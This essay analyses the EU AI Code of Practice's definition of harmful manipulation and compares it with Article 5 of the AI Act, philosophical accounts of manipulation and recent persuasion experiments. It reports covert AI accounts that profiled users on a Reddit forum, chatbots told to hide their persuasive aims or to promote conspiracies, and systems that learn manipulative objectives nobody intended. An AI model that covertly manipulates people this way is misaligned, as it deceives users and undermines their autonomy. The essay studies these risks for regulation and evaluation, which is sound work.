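The better reading is that enhancing a capability matters when it could lead to the kind of distortion described in the first sentence, and is not a systemic risk by itself. The phrase "This includes" could support the opposite reading, but that would make any very persuasive model a systemic risk regardless of how anybody might use it. Appendix 1.3 lists capabilities to "manipulate, persuade, or deceive" as potential *sources* of systemic risk, which would be odd if they were already the risk. The drafters had also explained in December 2024 that model capabilities "are not risks in themselves".

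### What the third sentence adds

According to the third sentence, such capabilities "could undermine" democratic processes and fundamental rights. The word "could" makes this a description of consequences rather than a requirement. If a scenario involves somebody using a company's model to start a bank run, the company cannot drop it just because no election or particular right is at stake. Depositors are a large population, and the first sentence covers beliefs about any subject.

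The definition then adds exploitation based on protected characteristics. The grammar is loose, because exploitation is neither a democratic process nor a right, but the phrase evidently refers to one way of violating people's rights. The Code doesn't list the characteristics. EU equality law usually protects sex, ethnic origin, religion, disability, age and sexual orientation. These are wider in some respects than the vulnerabilities in Article 5(1)(b), but they don't usually include poverty, which Article 5(1)(b) can cover.

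These few words matter because, as *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) points out, the list of specified risks otherwise barely mentions fundamental rights. The paper also notes that this part overlaps with the systemic risks that very large platforms must already assess under the Digital Services Act.

### Four versions in eight months

The drafters published three drafts between November 2024 and March 2025, and the final text in July 2025. The chairs' opening statement in the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists 427 submissions to an initial consultation, 354 on the first draft and 336 on the second.

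The Code's first draft had a category called "Persuasion and manipulation". According to a summary on Mondaq, a site that republishes law-firm briefings, the concern was that large-scale false information, falling trust in the media and oversimplified knowledge would harm democracy and human rights. The Australian law firm Gilbert + Tobin gave election interference as the example. This was a risk to public information in general, and it could arise without a manipulator, since people often spread false information by mistake and can lose trust in the media for many reasons.

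A month later, the European Commission's *Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) narrowed the category and renamed it "Large-scale, harmful manipulation". It defined this as facilitating large-scale manipulation with risks to fundamental rights or democratic values. The risk had to be specific to high-impact capabilities such as autonomy and persuasion. The examples were election interference and sophisticated, coordinated campaigns that harmfully distort "public discourse, knowledge and behaviour".

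The final definition differs from the December one in several ways:

| Element | December 2024 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Heading | Large-scale, harmful manipulation | Harmful manipulation |
| The model's role | Facilitating | Enabling |
| What is distorted | Public discourse, knowledge and behaviour (in the examples) | Behaviour or beliefs |
| Who is affected | Large-scale only | Large populations or high-stakes decision-makers |
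| Democracy and rights | Part of the definition | A possible consequence |
| Election interference | Named as an example | Not named |
| Protected characteristics | Not mentioned here | Named |

The biggest extension is the addition of high-stakes decision-makers. The final text expressly covers a model that helps an outsider to manipulate one finance minister, which would have been hard to describe as facilitating *large-scale* manipulation under the December wording. The final text also replaces public discourse with beliefs, so it covers some harms less clearly than the December wording did. For example, a group that uses a model to flood a forum until real users give up may damage public debate without changing what anybody believes. The company could still treat this as a distortion of behaviour, since people have stopped talking.

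The reference to protected characteristics may be left over from another category, large-scale illegal discrimination, which was a compulsory risk in the first two drafts. In the third, as Tech Policy Press reported, the drafters moved it to the optional list and left four compulsory risks, the same four as in the final Code.

Civil society groups objected strongly to that change. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) traced it to a narrow reading of the AI Act, under which providers must assess a risk only if it results directly from the capabilities that set the most advanced models apart. The drafters had argued that other laws deal better with risks to fundamental rights, but the Center answered that these laws have gaps. The Digital Services Act, for instance, requires risk assessments only from platforms and search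 engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, and the AI Act does not require a fundamental rights assessment for many products built on an advanced model. The Center's *Civil society's urgent warning* (2025), a joint letter to Commission Executive Vice-President Virkkunen, made a similar complaint about rights and sexual abuse material.

The critics got part of what they wanted in the final text. Discrimination, privacy and abuse material are among the examples that signatories must draw on when they compile their own list of risks. But a signatory can still conclude that one of these is not a systemic risk of its model, which it cannot do with manipulation.

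WITNESS (2025), a human rights organisation, argued that a company must address the risk of manipulation whenever there is a reasonable possibility that somebody could use its model to manipulate people, even if the company designed the model for other purposes. The word "enabling" is compatible with this position because it doesn't refer to the developer's purpose.

Hugging Face, a company that hosts openly available models, criticised the draft from the opposite direction. Its *EU AI Act* (2025) accepted that developers could measure and mitigate cyber offence but argued for taking the other three risks off the compulsory list, at least until the next review. The company saw no convincing evidence that the performance of the best models played a major role in phenomena such as misinformation on platforms. It also objected that the draft left developers to define both "harmful" and "manipulation",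 although their commercial interests may conflict with public health. It said large companies could produce results loosely related to the theme, while small, open developers had no agreed scientific method for proving their diligence.

The point about evidence is weaker than it looks. The spread of misinformation on platforms depends heavily on the platforms themselves, so a model's small role there is weak evidence of how well it can influence someone in a long private conversation. The point about definitions was a good one, and the drafters have only partly addressed it. The final text names the targets and the means, which helps evaluators, but developers must still decide for themselves when influence becomes distortion.

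The European Partnership for Democracy (2025), a network of democracy-support organisations, made a related complaint in September 2025, after the Code was published. It welcomed the mention of democratic processes but called the language abstract and asked for named threats, such as personalised political advertising, deepfake messages and synthetic voice calls that discourage people from voting. The definition already seems broad enough to cover all of these, but naming them would have changed the assessment, because under the glossary's rule on "including" every signatory would have had to cover them. The December draft did name election interference, but only as an example, introduced by the words "for example".

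In a box added to the Code's second draft, the AI Office noted that systemic risk must mean the same thing for all providers, whether or not they sign the Code, and that the list of risks might therefore belong in the Office's own guidelines. The final list stayed in the Code.

### The duties that follow

The classification of harmful manipulation as a specified systemic risk first matters under Measure 2.1 of the Code. A company must include all four specified risks and decides for itself which other risks are systemic. For example, it can't leave out manipulation because its model is intended for programming. It can only show later that the risk is low.

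Measure 2.2 then requires an appropriate number of scenarios, in appropriate detail, in which the risk might materialise. The definition probably matters most at this step, because the scenarios determine much of the later testing. One scenario might involve a political consultancy that runs thousands of long conversations with undecided voters under invented names. In another, officials might prepare a minister's briefings with an assistant that somebody has instructed to favour one side in a trade dispute. A company that thought only of elections and mass propaganda would write only the first of these.

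In the analysis stage, the company gathers information that is not specific to its model, from sources such as research, incident databases and interviews. This includes information on how models affect vulnerable groups. Measure 3.2 also requires evaluations that are at least state of the art, with some open-ended testing to find unexpected behaviour. The suggested methods include simulations and human uplift studies, which measure how much better people perform a task with the model's help. For manipulation, a study could have people write messages to voters with and without the model, then compare how far each set changes the voters' minds.

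Appendix 3 sets quality standards for these evaluations. Results must carry over to real-world conditions, which is difficult for manipulation because participants in a study know that they are being studied and have little at stake. Using simulated voters costs less and avoids harming people, but the company must then show that they respond as real voters would. Testers must also draw out the model's abilities at least as well as a relevant wrongdoer could and, where appropriate, they get the version with the fewest safeguards. A model's refusal to write propaganda therefore doesn't show that it is bad at writing it. The drafters consider at least 20 business days appropriate for most evaluations.

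Independent outside experts must also evaluate the model, with two exceptions. The first applies if the company searched early and found nobody qualified, in which case it must allow for the extra uncertainty. The second applies if the model is "similarly safe or safer" compared with a reference model. To qualify, it must have no materially different risk scenarios, score at most negligibly higher on relevant light-weight benchmarks, and have no known feature that would materially increase the risk.

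The Code allows a surprisingly wide choice of reference model. A company can use any model placed on the market before the chapter was published, even one never assessed for manipulation under the Code, provided that the company knows enough about the model and has no reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable. The exception will rarely help a new flagship model, which should outperform models from early 2025 on almost any benchmark, but it is more useful for smaller and cheaper releases.

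Under Measure 3.3, the signatory models how the risk could lead to harm, and under Measure 3.4 it estimates the probability and severity of that harm. These measures address the word "harmful", which appears in the heading but not in the definition itself. The estimate may be a range of figures or a single qualitative rating such as "moderate". A signatory can therefore comply without putting a number on the chance that its model will swing an election, which is reasonable because any such number would be mostly guesswork.

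The company has less freedom when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. Measure 4.1 requires measurable risk tiers defined in terms of the model's capabilities, including at least one tier that the model has not reached. A company may use other criteria if tiers are unsuitable, but only for systemic risks outside the specified four. If the drafters had followed Hugging Face's advice and made manipulation optional, a developer could have argued that nobody knows how to measure manipulation and proposed other criteria.

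This rule doesn't quite fit the definition. Whether a model endangers a large population depends not only on its skill in persuasion but also on how many people use it, who controls it and how well voters can check what they hear. The December draft would have allowed tiers based only on harmful scenarios, expected harm, or the scale and type of use. The final text allows a company to add factors such as risk estimates to a tier, but every tier must include capabilities. "Severe influence on democracy" would therefore fail as a tier. "Changes the opinions of twice as many participants as a professional campaigner does" would have the right form, though the company would still have to justify the number.

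The December text also aimed to make tiers comparable across signatories where possible. Measure 4.1 no longer contains that aim, so two companies can set quite different limits for manipulation and both follow the procedure. Each must justify its choice to the AI Office and include a safety margin for problems such as tests that understate what the model can do.

Measure 4.2 is strict on paper. A signatory may go ahead with developing, releasing or using a model only if it has determined that the systemic risks are acceptable. Otherwise it must, as necessary, hold back, restrict, withdraw or recall the model, add safeguards and repeat the assessment. Safeguards might include training the model to refuse certain requests, filtering its output or limiting access to vetted users. They are easier to design for bomb-making instructions than for persuasion, because a request for a moving speech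 looks much the same whether it comes from a charity or a disinformation unit.

### The definition in practice

Signatories discuss how to apply the Code with the AI Office in the Signatory Taskforce. At its third meeting, in March 2026, participants examined how companies should identify harmful manipulation scenarios and forecast future capabilities, according to CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation*, a report from a civil society project on digital policy. Both subjects correspond to existing duties. Measure 2.2 requires the scenarios, and Measure 1.1 requires each company to estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier its models have reached so far. The signatories were still discussing how to identify scenarios eight months after the Code's publication, which suggests that the definition alone had not given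 them enough guidance.

At the fourth meeting, on 17 July 2026, the AI Office discussed how information about the use and behaviour of models after release could support monitoring and complement earlier evaluations, according to CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency*. This information would be particularly valuable for manipulation, since a laboratory can't easily reproduce months of conversation between a person and a chatbot. It also raises a privacy problem, because the evidence consists of people's private conversations. The Code suggests privacy-preserving analysis of inputs and outputs as one method.

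*Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026), published by Google, a signatory of the Code, presents new findings from Google DeepMind on the potential for people to misuse AI for harmful manipulation, which it describes as the ability to alter thought and behaviour in "negative and deceptive ways". Like the Code's definition, this covers both what people think and what they do, but it is narrower in two respects. It starts from misuse, whereas the Code's term "enabling" is not expressly limited to misuse. It also combines "negative" with "deceptive", whereas under the Code persuasion or personalised targeting can be enough without deception.

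The difference would matter if Google applied that description when choosing what to test. Suppose a campaign used a model to send each voter true facts selected to frighten that person into staying at home. King's wording might exclude this because nothing in the messages is false, although a broad view of deception could include misleading selection. Under the Code, personalised targeting is enough to satisfy the means requirement, so Google would have to consider whether the campaign amounts to strategic distortion. But King's description does not mention large populations or important decision-makers, so it also covers the manipulation of one ordinary user, which the Code's definition leaves out.

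## Persuasion and manipulation

Persuasion is one of the three means of harmful manipulation in the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, along with deception and personalised targeting. The European Commission, in its Guidelines, treats persuasion as the opposite of manipulation and excludes "lawful persuasion" from the Article 5 ban (paragraphs 127 to 133).

Suppose a political party builds a chatbot that discusses its tax plan with millions of voters. The chatbot tells everyone that it works for the party, and its facts are right. Under the Guidelines, this is a very clear case of lawful persuasion. Under the Code, the case is harder for the developer of the underlying model. The chatbot is part of a strategy, reaches a large population and uses a means the Code lists, so the answer depends on whether changing voters' minds in this way is a "distortion".

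The two texts don't strictly contradict each other, since a company may have to assess the risk of something legal. But they seem to differ on whether honest persuasion can be manipulation.

### The Commission's markers of persuasion

The Commission describes six markers of lawful persuasion but does not define it. The markers are openness, relevant and accurate information, respect for autonomy, consent, benefit to both sides, and compliance with other law. The Commission doesn't say how many of them a system must meet, and it qualifies several with words like "often" and "in certain cases". The markers work well for easy cases, such as classifying recommendations based on transparent algorithms and user controls as persuasion, and imperceptible images that steer people's choices as manipulation.

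Openness is the most demanding marker. In paragraph 128, the European Commission expects persuasion to involve explaining "the AI system's objectives and functioning". A campaign chatbot might carry a clear notice that it is an AI, as Article 50 of the AI Act has required since 2 August 2026, while its operator has instructed it to hide that it is trying to win support for a policy. People would know they were talking to an AI but not what it was for, so it would lack this marker. A lack of openness can only be a warning sign of manipulation, not proof of it, because very few advertisements explain how they work, yet the Commission accepts in paragraph 133 that advertising is not manipulative in itself.

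An energy company's chatbot might accurately describe households that saved money with a heat pump but never mention the cost of installation. The Commission asks for *relevant* and accurate information, and the cost is clearly relevant, so the omission counts against the company. Omissions are harder to judge in politics, because no persuader mentions everything, and in a debate about immigration each side thinks the other leaves out the facts that matter.

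The Commission allows persuasion to appeal to both reason and emotions, so an emotional appeal can still respect autonomy. The Future of Privacy Forum reads the Guidelines as leaving emotional appeals outside the ban if they are transparent and accurate. On that reading, a stop-smoking app could show its user pictures of diseased lungs. If the app sent the pictures at two in the morning because its data showed that this user is most easily frightened then, they would be just as accurate, but the timing would exploit a moment when the user is likely to reason poorly. Most people would probably call that manipulative, but respect for autonomy doesn't explain why, because the Commission describes manipulation as undermining autonomy and persuasion as respecting it. Saying that the app undermines autonomy is therefore closer to calling it manipulative than to giving evidence that it is.

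Paragraph 130 of the Guidelines gives the example of an AI system that uses subliminal techniques to help people learn a foreign language better and faster. The European Commission says that this is not manipulative if the system operates transparently and users make a free and informed choice to use it, even though Article 5(1)(a) names such techniques and contains no exception for consent. Students can't notice the stimuli during the lesson, so knowing about them beforehand has to substitute for awareness at the time. That seems reasonable, since a patient who agrees to an anaesthetic is in much the same position.

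The example hardly tests consent. Learning Spanish vocabulary faster harms nobody, so the course would escape Article 5 even if the company had kept the technique secret. In paragraph 134, the Commission also clears a chatbot that uses the same kind of subliminal technique to help people stop smoking, but there it relies on the absence of significant harm and does not mention consent.

Consent would matter if the language course were harmful. Suppose the hidden cues also make students anxious whenever they skip a lesson, and some of them stop sleeping. Students who agreed only to faster learning have not consented to this. If the company had disclosed the anxiety and students had signed up anyway, the Commission's reasoning would suggest that this was lawful persuasion, but the text of Article 5 contains no consent defence. The company's best legal argument would be that the technique did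 not impair an informed decision, because the students had made one when they enrolled. For medical treatment, the Commission asks for explicit consent and compliance with the law and medical standards, but language schools have no comparable standards to meet.

People can also consent to persuasion without consenting to the methods used. *How Far Did They Go?* (2026) analyses a discontinued experiment on Change My View, a Reddit forum where members invite others to argue with them. Over four months, 34 covert AI accounts posted more than 1,500 comments, tailored to each user's gender, age, ethnicity and politics, which were inferred from earlier posts. The members had asked for arguments, but not for invented identities or profiling, and they objected when they found out. By the Commission's standard, their consent is not valid because they didn't know about the techniques. Article 5 would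 probably still not cover the experiment unless somebody could show significant harm.

Mutual benefit does not reliably distinguish persuasion from manipulation. The Commission contrasts a system that analyses customers' emotions with their knowledge, to give them better support, and one that secretly detects when a customer is most likely to buy, then offers products at higher prices. But honest persuasion often benefits only one side. A chatbot that gives accurate reasons for donating to charity leaves the donor poorer, and a debt collector's chatbot that politely explains why somebody owes money is not used for that person's benefit. Manipulation can also be well meant, as when a carer lies to get a patient to eat.

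Finally, the European Commission considers systems that comply with other laws more likely to be engaged in lawful persuasion. This makes sense for data protection law, which already requires consent to certain personalised advertising to be free and informed. Compliance means much less where no other law applies. For example, EU rules on political advertising require advertisers to identify their advertisements and name the sponsor, but these rules do not govern AI chatbots, as Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) point out in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*. A campaign chatbot that conceals its sponsor may therefore comply with the advertising rules only because they don't cover it.

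### What philosophers mean by manipulation

Philosophers disagree about what separates manipulation from persuasion, and their main accounts help to show what the two legal texts have in common.

In *Online Manipulation* (2019), Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence. Persuasion appeals openly to a person's capacity to deliberate. Coercion removes the acceptable alternatives, and the victim knows it. Manipulation covertly exploits weaknesses in how a person makes decisions, so that they act on someone else's plan while believing the decision is their own. This account fits online profiling well. The standard objection is that much manipulation is not hidden. Someone being guilt-tripped, for example, usually knows what is happening and gives in anyway.

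A second group of accounts concerns how manipulation affects the target's reasoning. In *Manipulative Actions* (1996), Robert Noggle compares beliefs, desires and emotions to levers that can be in better or worse positions. A manipulator tries to move them away from what the manipulator takes to be the ideal setting, by causing a false belief or by stirring up an emotion that the facts don't warrant. Iago does both when he makes Othello jealous. Noggle's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), distinguishes this kind of trickery from influence that bypasses reason, as subliminal images are meant to do. Moti Gorin objected in 2014 that manipulators can also use good reasons. A campaigner who quotes sound evidence, but would have quoted nonsense if it worked better, may still be manipulating the audience.

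The encyclopedia entry also describes manipulation as pressure that falls short of coercion, such as nagging, emotional blackmail or the threat of a friend's disapproval. This account explains why a guilt trip is manipulative, but not why a comforting lie is. Some philosophers conclude that the word "manipulation" covers more than one kind of influence.

Micah Carroll, Alan Chan, Henry Ashton and David Krueger adapted these ideas to AI in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023). They sort existing notions of manipulation by four factors: incentives, intent, covertness and harm. They leave harm out of their own definition, under which a system is manipulative if it acts *as if* it were pursuing an incentive to change a person intentionally and covertly. Because of the "as if", applying the definition doesn't require deciding whether a machine really has intentions.

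The European Commission cites Carroll and colleagues in a footnote to the Guidelines, but only for the point that a system can learn manipulative techniques from its training data, not for their definition of manipulation. Still, the Commission's view is closest to theirs and to Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum's. It writes that manipulation involves covert techniques "in most cases", and in paragraph 123 it calls the "primarily covert nature of the influence" a key element of Article 5(1)(a). Unlike them, it also covers influence that people notice but can't resist, and it requires significant harm.

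The Code is harder to match to any one of these accounts. Its word "distortion" resembles Noggle's picture of levers in the wrong position, and deception is his central example. But all the accounts contrast manipulation with ordinary rational persuasion, whereas the Code names persuasion as a means of manipulation.

| Account | What makes influence manipulative | In Article 5 and the Guidelines | In the Code |
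|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden influence | The target does not notice it | Central, though not always necessary | An emphasis, not a condition |
| Bypassed or misdirected reason | It avoids or corrupts the target's reasoning | Subliminal and deceptive techniques, exploited biases | Deception, and perhaps "distortion" |
| Pressure | It makes refusal costly or unpleasant | Influence that people notice but can't resist | Not named, though "persuasion" might include it |
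| Carroll and colleagues | The system acts as if it intends to change people covertly | Cited, but not for the definition | Not used, though "strategic" is similar to intent |

### Two readings of the Code

How much honest persuasion the Code covers depends on how one reads "distortion". On a narrow reading, the word filters honest persuasion out:

1. Harmful manipulation requires a distortion of behaviour or beliefs.
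2. Influence distorts people's behaviour or beliefs only if it interferes with their reasoning, for example through falsehoods, misleading omissions or pressure.
3. Honest persuasion gives people reasons that they can examine and reject, so it does not interfere with their reasoning.
4. Honest persuasion is therefore not harmful manipulation, on any scale.

The argument depends mostly on the second premise, which ordinary usage in the field supports. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, describes persuasion as giving reasons that people can inspect and reject, and manipulation as using deceit to avoid that process. El-Sayed and Brown (2024) similarly separate rationally persuasive AI, which relies on relevant facts and sound reasoning, from manipulative AI, which exploits cognitive biases or misrepresents information. Google DeepMind (2026) adds a further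 requirement that beneficial persuasion must help people to make choices in their own interest. Honest arguments for a choice that benefits somebody else, such as a donation, therefore do not count as beneficial persuasion, even though they involve no trickery.

The narrow reading can count persuasion as a means of distortion even when it deceives no one, provided it interferes with reasoning. For example, a model that wears voters down with guilt, or contacts them whenever they are most frightened, may never say anything false. This answers the best objection to the narrow reading, which is that it makes the word "persuasion" redundant. The objection assumes that persuasion counts only when it deceives, in which case the drafters had no reason to list it next to deception.

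On the wide reading, strategic persuasion of a large population is enough:

1. The Code lists persuasion and deception as alternatives, so a model can enable harmful manipulation without deceiving anybody.
2. Somebody distorts a population's beliefs by moving them, as part of a strategy, away from where people's own discussions would have taken them.
3. A model can help somebody do this with honest arguments alone, by arguing for the same side in millions of conversations.
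4. Strategic mass persuasion is therefore harmful manipulation, even if every statement is true.

This argument takes the list of means at face value and addresses a real concern, that public opinion might come to depend on who has the most persuasive model. But its second premise implies that every successful election campaign and vaccination drive distorts what people believe. "Distortion" would then add almost nothing to "strategic", and the heading's "harmful" would be misleading. A defender could reply that the Code bans nothing, so covering too much would require some extra testing by companies without restricting campaigners. That is only partly true, because a developer that finds the risk unacceptable might have to make its model refuse to help an honest campaign.

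The narrow reading is better, mainly because it leaves no word in the definition redundant. For the party's tax chatbot, this means the developer can treat the honest conversations as acceptable in principle. The developer would still have to measure how persuasive the model is, because a model that can win voters over to a tax plan with true statements might also win them over with false ones if a party used it to lie.

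### What the experiments measured

Whether influence that people don't notice is also the most powerful is a question that researchers can test, and 2026 brought several large experiments.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments comparing AI models with human persuaders, with 6,923 participants and almost 19,000 conversations. In the first three, British participants rated a policy position from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI model or a human, and rated it again. The researchers did not tell participants which kind of partner they had. They compared the results with those of a control group that chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

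The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the topics, received pay for about eight hours of research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They moved opinion by 8.3 percentage points more than the control conversation did, and AI moved it by a further 4.6 points. Professional canvassers moved opinion by 6.9 points, 5.9 fewer than AI. In the fourth experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence, compared with 6.6 pence for canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years.

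AI did this by arguing. The researchers had instructed it to persuade with information, and it wrote 294 words per message, compared with the debaters' 54. When the researchers limited it to human length and speed, it lost its lead over debaters who had received extra coaching. Across both humans and AI, the average number of checkable claims in a conversation strongly predicted how far opinions moved. Participants didn't know for certain who was writing, but they could see everything that persuaded them.

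The researchers contacted participants again after five to ten months and found that AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. They could no longer detect any effect on donations. Changing opinions and changing actions may also require different approaches. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports sizeable effects on political behaviour, but Hackenburg and colleagues cite it for the finding that conversations full of information are less effective at moving people to act. The distinction between opinions and actions matters because Article 5 requires a decision, not just a new opinion.

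### Does hiding the aim make persuasion stronger?

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, compared hidden and open persuasion by randomly assigning 3,160 people to three groups. For eight weeks, one group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. The other two groups used an unmodified chatbot, and one of them then had a single, openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while the one open conversation moved them by 0.36. These effects are equivalent to shifts of 1 and 21 percentage points on a yes-or-no question about the policy.

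Openness may not explain why persuasion was far stronger in the open group, because the groups also differed in how much they discussed the policy. People in the open group spent a whole conversation on it, while people in the hidden group met the arguments only when the topic arose, which for an economic policy may not have been often. The experiment shows that slipping arguments into everyday chats is a weak way to change minds, but not whether the same argument works better or worse when the speaker hides its purpose.

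Rauchfleisch and Jungherr tested this by keeping the chatbot the same and changing only what people knew about it. In July 2026, 1,500 British adults talked to a chatbot that argued for one of 60 policies and had instructions to conceal its goal. Without any notice, support for the policy rose by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale. A prominent label identifying the chatbot as AI made no real difference, and support rose by 13.1 points. When the notice also disclosed the chatbot's aim and quoted its instructions, support rose by only 6.3 points.

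The label probably failed because participants already knew they were talking to an AI. At least 98% of them in every group, including the one without a label, said afterwards that it was an AI. Concealing the chatbot's purpose roughly doubled the effect, which is the strongest evidence that concealment makes persuasion more powerful. However, participants who saw the disclosure learned both that the chatbot was meant to persuade them and that somebody had ordered it to hide this, and the second fact alone might put people off.

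*Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) reports a result that fits that suspicion. In the study, chatbots argued with Americans who believed in conspiracy theories. Telling one group in advance that the AI would try to change their minds did not detectably weaken the effect. With 132 people in that group, the study had a good chance of detecting a drop of half but could have missed a smaller one. Instructing the AI to persuade without facts or arguments did weaken the effect substantially. People may mind a campaign whose intentions are hidden more than an open attempt to prove them wrong. The subject matter also differed, and decisive evidence is easier to bring against a conspiracy theory than for a policy.

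Knowing that the speaker is a machine could even make people easier to persuade. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes studies in which everyone talked to a language model about questions such as whether to exercise in the morning or the evening, but the researchers told some participants that their partner was human. Those who thought they were talking to an AI changed their minds more and argued back less, apparently because they saw little point in trying to convince a machine. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr found no such effect from their label, so the effect may depend on the topic or on what people assume when they aren't told. Either way, the notice that Article 50 requires looks like poor protection against persuasion.

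### Persuasiveness and truth

Accuracy is another of the Commission's markers. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), a study of 19 models, found that the training and prompting methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their statements less accurate. Hackenburg and colleagues have since found that some models were more accurate on average than the human persuaders while others were much less accurate, which suggests that a developer can build a model that is both persuasive and reasonably truthful.

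Listeners' responses give developers little reason to make their models' claims more accurate. In the experiments with expert persuaders, accurate and inaccurate claims had about the same association with changes of opinion. Participants who heard a larger share of inaccurate claims were hardly more likely to feel that their partner had lied (the correlation was 0.05). Falsehoods in a friendly argument are therefore hidden from the listener even when the attempt to persuade is open, and hiding a falsehood matters more than hiding the attempt.

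In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) instructed models to argue for or against a conspiracy theory that participants were unsure about. Among the 3,996 Americans who took part, the models could substantially raise belief as well as lower it, and participants talked into a theory trusted AI more than those talked out of one. A simple instruction to use only accurate information sharply reduced the models' ability to promote conspiracies, and GPT-5.2 refused almost every time. Later corrections also reversed the increase in belief. Accuracy is therefore a useful marker for developers, who can enforce it, but users cannot provide this protection for themselves.

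### What follows for a definition built on hiddenness

The largest shifts in these results came from long, direct arguments, which doesn't support the assumption that the most powerful influence goes unnoticed. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr found that hiding an argument's purpose can make it more persuasive, but their chatbot still moved people by 6.3 points after full disclosure. An evaluator who looked only for covert techniques would miss most of current models' ability to persuade.

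Hiding an attempt to persuade may matter more for reaching people than for changing their minds. An open conversation works only if people agree to have it, and in the experiments researchers paid them to. Velez and colleagues therefore conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, finds no evidence that the effects seen in studies have appeared in the real world. A covert campaign doesn't need its audience's agreement, so it could reach far more people, although the eight-week experiment suggests that it would barely change each person's views.

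Hidden techniques are not always the most powerful, but this mismatch is not a serious flaw in Article 5. The ban protects people's ability to decide for themselves, and a person who changes their mind after hearing good arguments has exercised that ability. It prohibits deceptive techniques even when the attempt to persuade is open, if the other conditions hold. The ban therefore does not cover honest use of the most effective known technique, which is a defensible choice for a law with such high fines.

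The Code has to address how persuasive a model could be, because signatories assess what it could do if misused. Its emphasis on conversations over several turns has some support. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion*, talking with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than reading a single message from it, and the difference for GPT-4.5 was 52%. But for conspiracy beliefs, Costello, Pennycook and Rand found that one tailored message worked about as well as a dialogue. The word "strategic" also looks well chosen. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that telling a model to argue for a side made it much more persuasive, while its ordinary political slant had no detectable effect. The emphasis on influence that people can't detect has weaker support, unless it includes undetected falsehoods as well as undetected attempts to persuade.

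A company that follows the Code should therefore also test open persuasion and compare models, since they differ considerably. In surveys of 19,145 people, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, found that the seven models they tested outperformed standard campaign advertisements. Claude models were the most persuasive and Grok the least. But measuring how far opinions moved doesn't show whether the model distorted anything. Opinions might shift by 12 points because people learned something true or because they came to believe something false. To apply the narrow reading, the company would also have to check the model's claims, as Hackenburg and colleagues did, and look for pressure and misleading omissions, which are much harder to count.

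## Whose aim and whose act count

A study can measure how much a chatbot changes people's opinions without showing whether anyone intended the change. The wording of both legal texts suggests that intent matters. The Code's definition requires a "strategic" distortion of behaviour or beliefs. Article 5(1)(a) refers to "purposefully" manipulative techniques, and covers them if they have "the objective, or the effect" of materially distorting behaviour.

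The Code requires the distortion itself to be strategic, whereas Article 5 requires the technique to be purposeful and allows the distortion to be either its aim or a side effect. Suppose a company designs a fitness app to shame users into opening it every day, and some of them start exercising to exhaustion. The shaming is purposeful, but the exhaustion is a side effect. On this reading, no word of Article 5 is redundant, and someone must still have intended to manipulate. The European Commission goes further and does not require that any person intended it.

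### Manipulation that nobody intended

In paragraph 69 of the Guidelines, the European Commission extends the ban to systems that manipulate people "without any human intending them to do so". It reasons that Article 5 prohibits systems that deploy certain techniques, and a system can deploy them itself, whatever its makers intended. In paragraph 73, the Commission applies the same reasoning to deception.

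The Commission says in paragraph 82 that the "objective" of distorting behaviour can likewise belong to the provider, the deployer or the system itself, because the AI Act defines AI systems as pursuing "explicit or implicit objectives". For example, a company might train a news app to maximise reading time, and the app might learn that anxious people read for longer. Maximising reading time is then the explicit objective, and making people anxious has become an implicit one. The Commission also separates the objective from the system's "intended purpose", which is the use the provider describes in its instructions and marketing. A label such as "for entertainment only" therefore doesn't settle what the system's objective is.

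There is a decent argument against this reading. Recital 29 of the AI Act says that nobody need intend to cause *significant harm*, but it does not say that nobody need intend to manipulate. The recital also warns against assuming an "intention to distort behaviour" where the distortion comes from outside factors that the company could not foresee. That warning would be pointless if intention never mattered. In paragraph 96, the Commission treats the warning as a point about causation and omits the word "intention". Other language versions strengthen this argument. The English "purposefully" is *absichtlich* in German and *délibérément* in French, both of which suggest a deliberate choice. All language versions of an EU law are equally authentic, and when they differ the Court of Justice looks to the law's purpose and structure.

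Article 5's purpose and structure favour the Commission's reading. The words "or the effect" would achieve little if an authority always had to prove what a company's engineers intended, especially when no engineer wrote the behaviour in question. But the word "purposefully" is the weakest point in the Commission's case. An authority could partly avoid this problem by relying on deception, which the Commission treats as a separate category requiring only a deceptive effect. That approach is also open to challenge, because "purposefully manipulative or deceptive" can be read as requiring a purpose for both.

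### Does "strategic" need a planner?

The Code has no equivalent of Article 5's phrase "or the effect", so the Code's word "strategic" might exclude distortion that nobody planned. If "strategic" does require a plan, the next question is whose plan counts.

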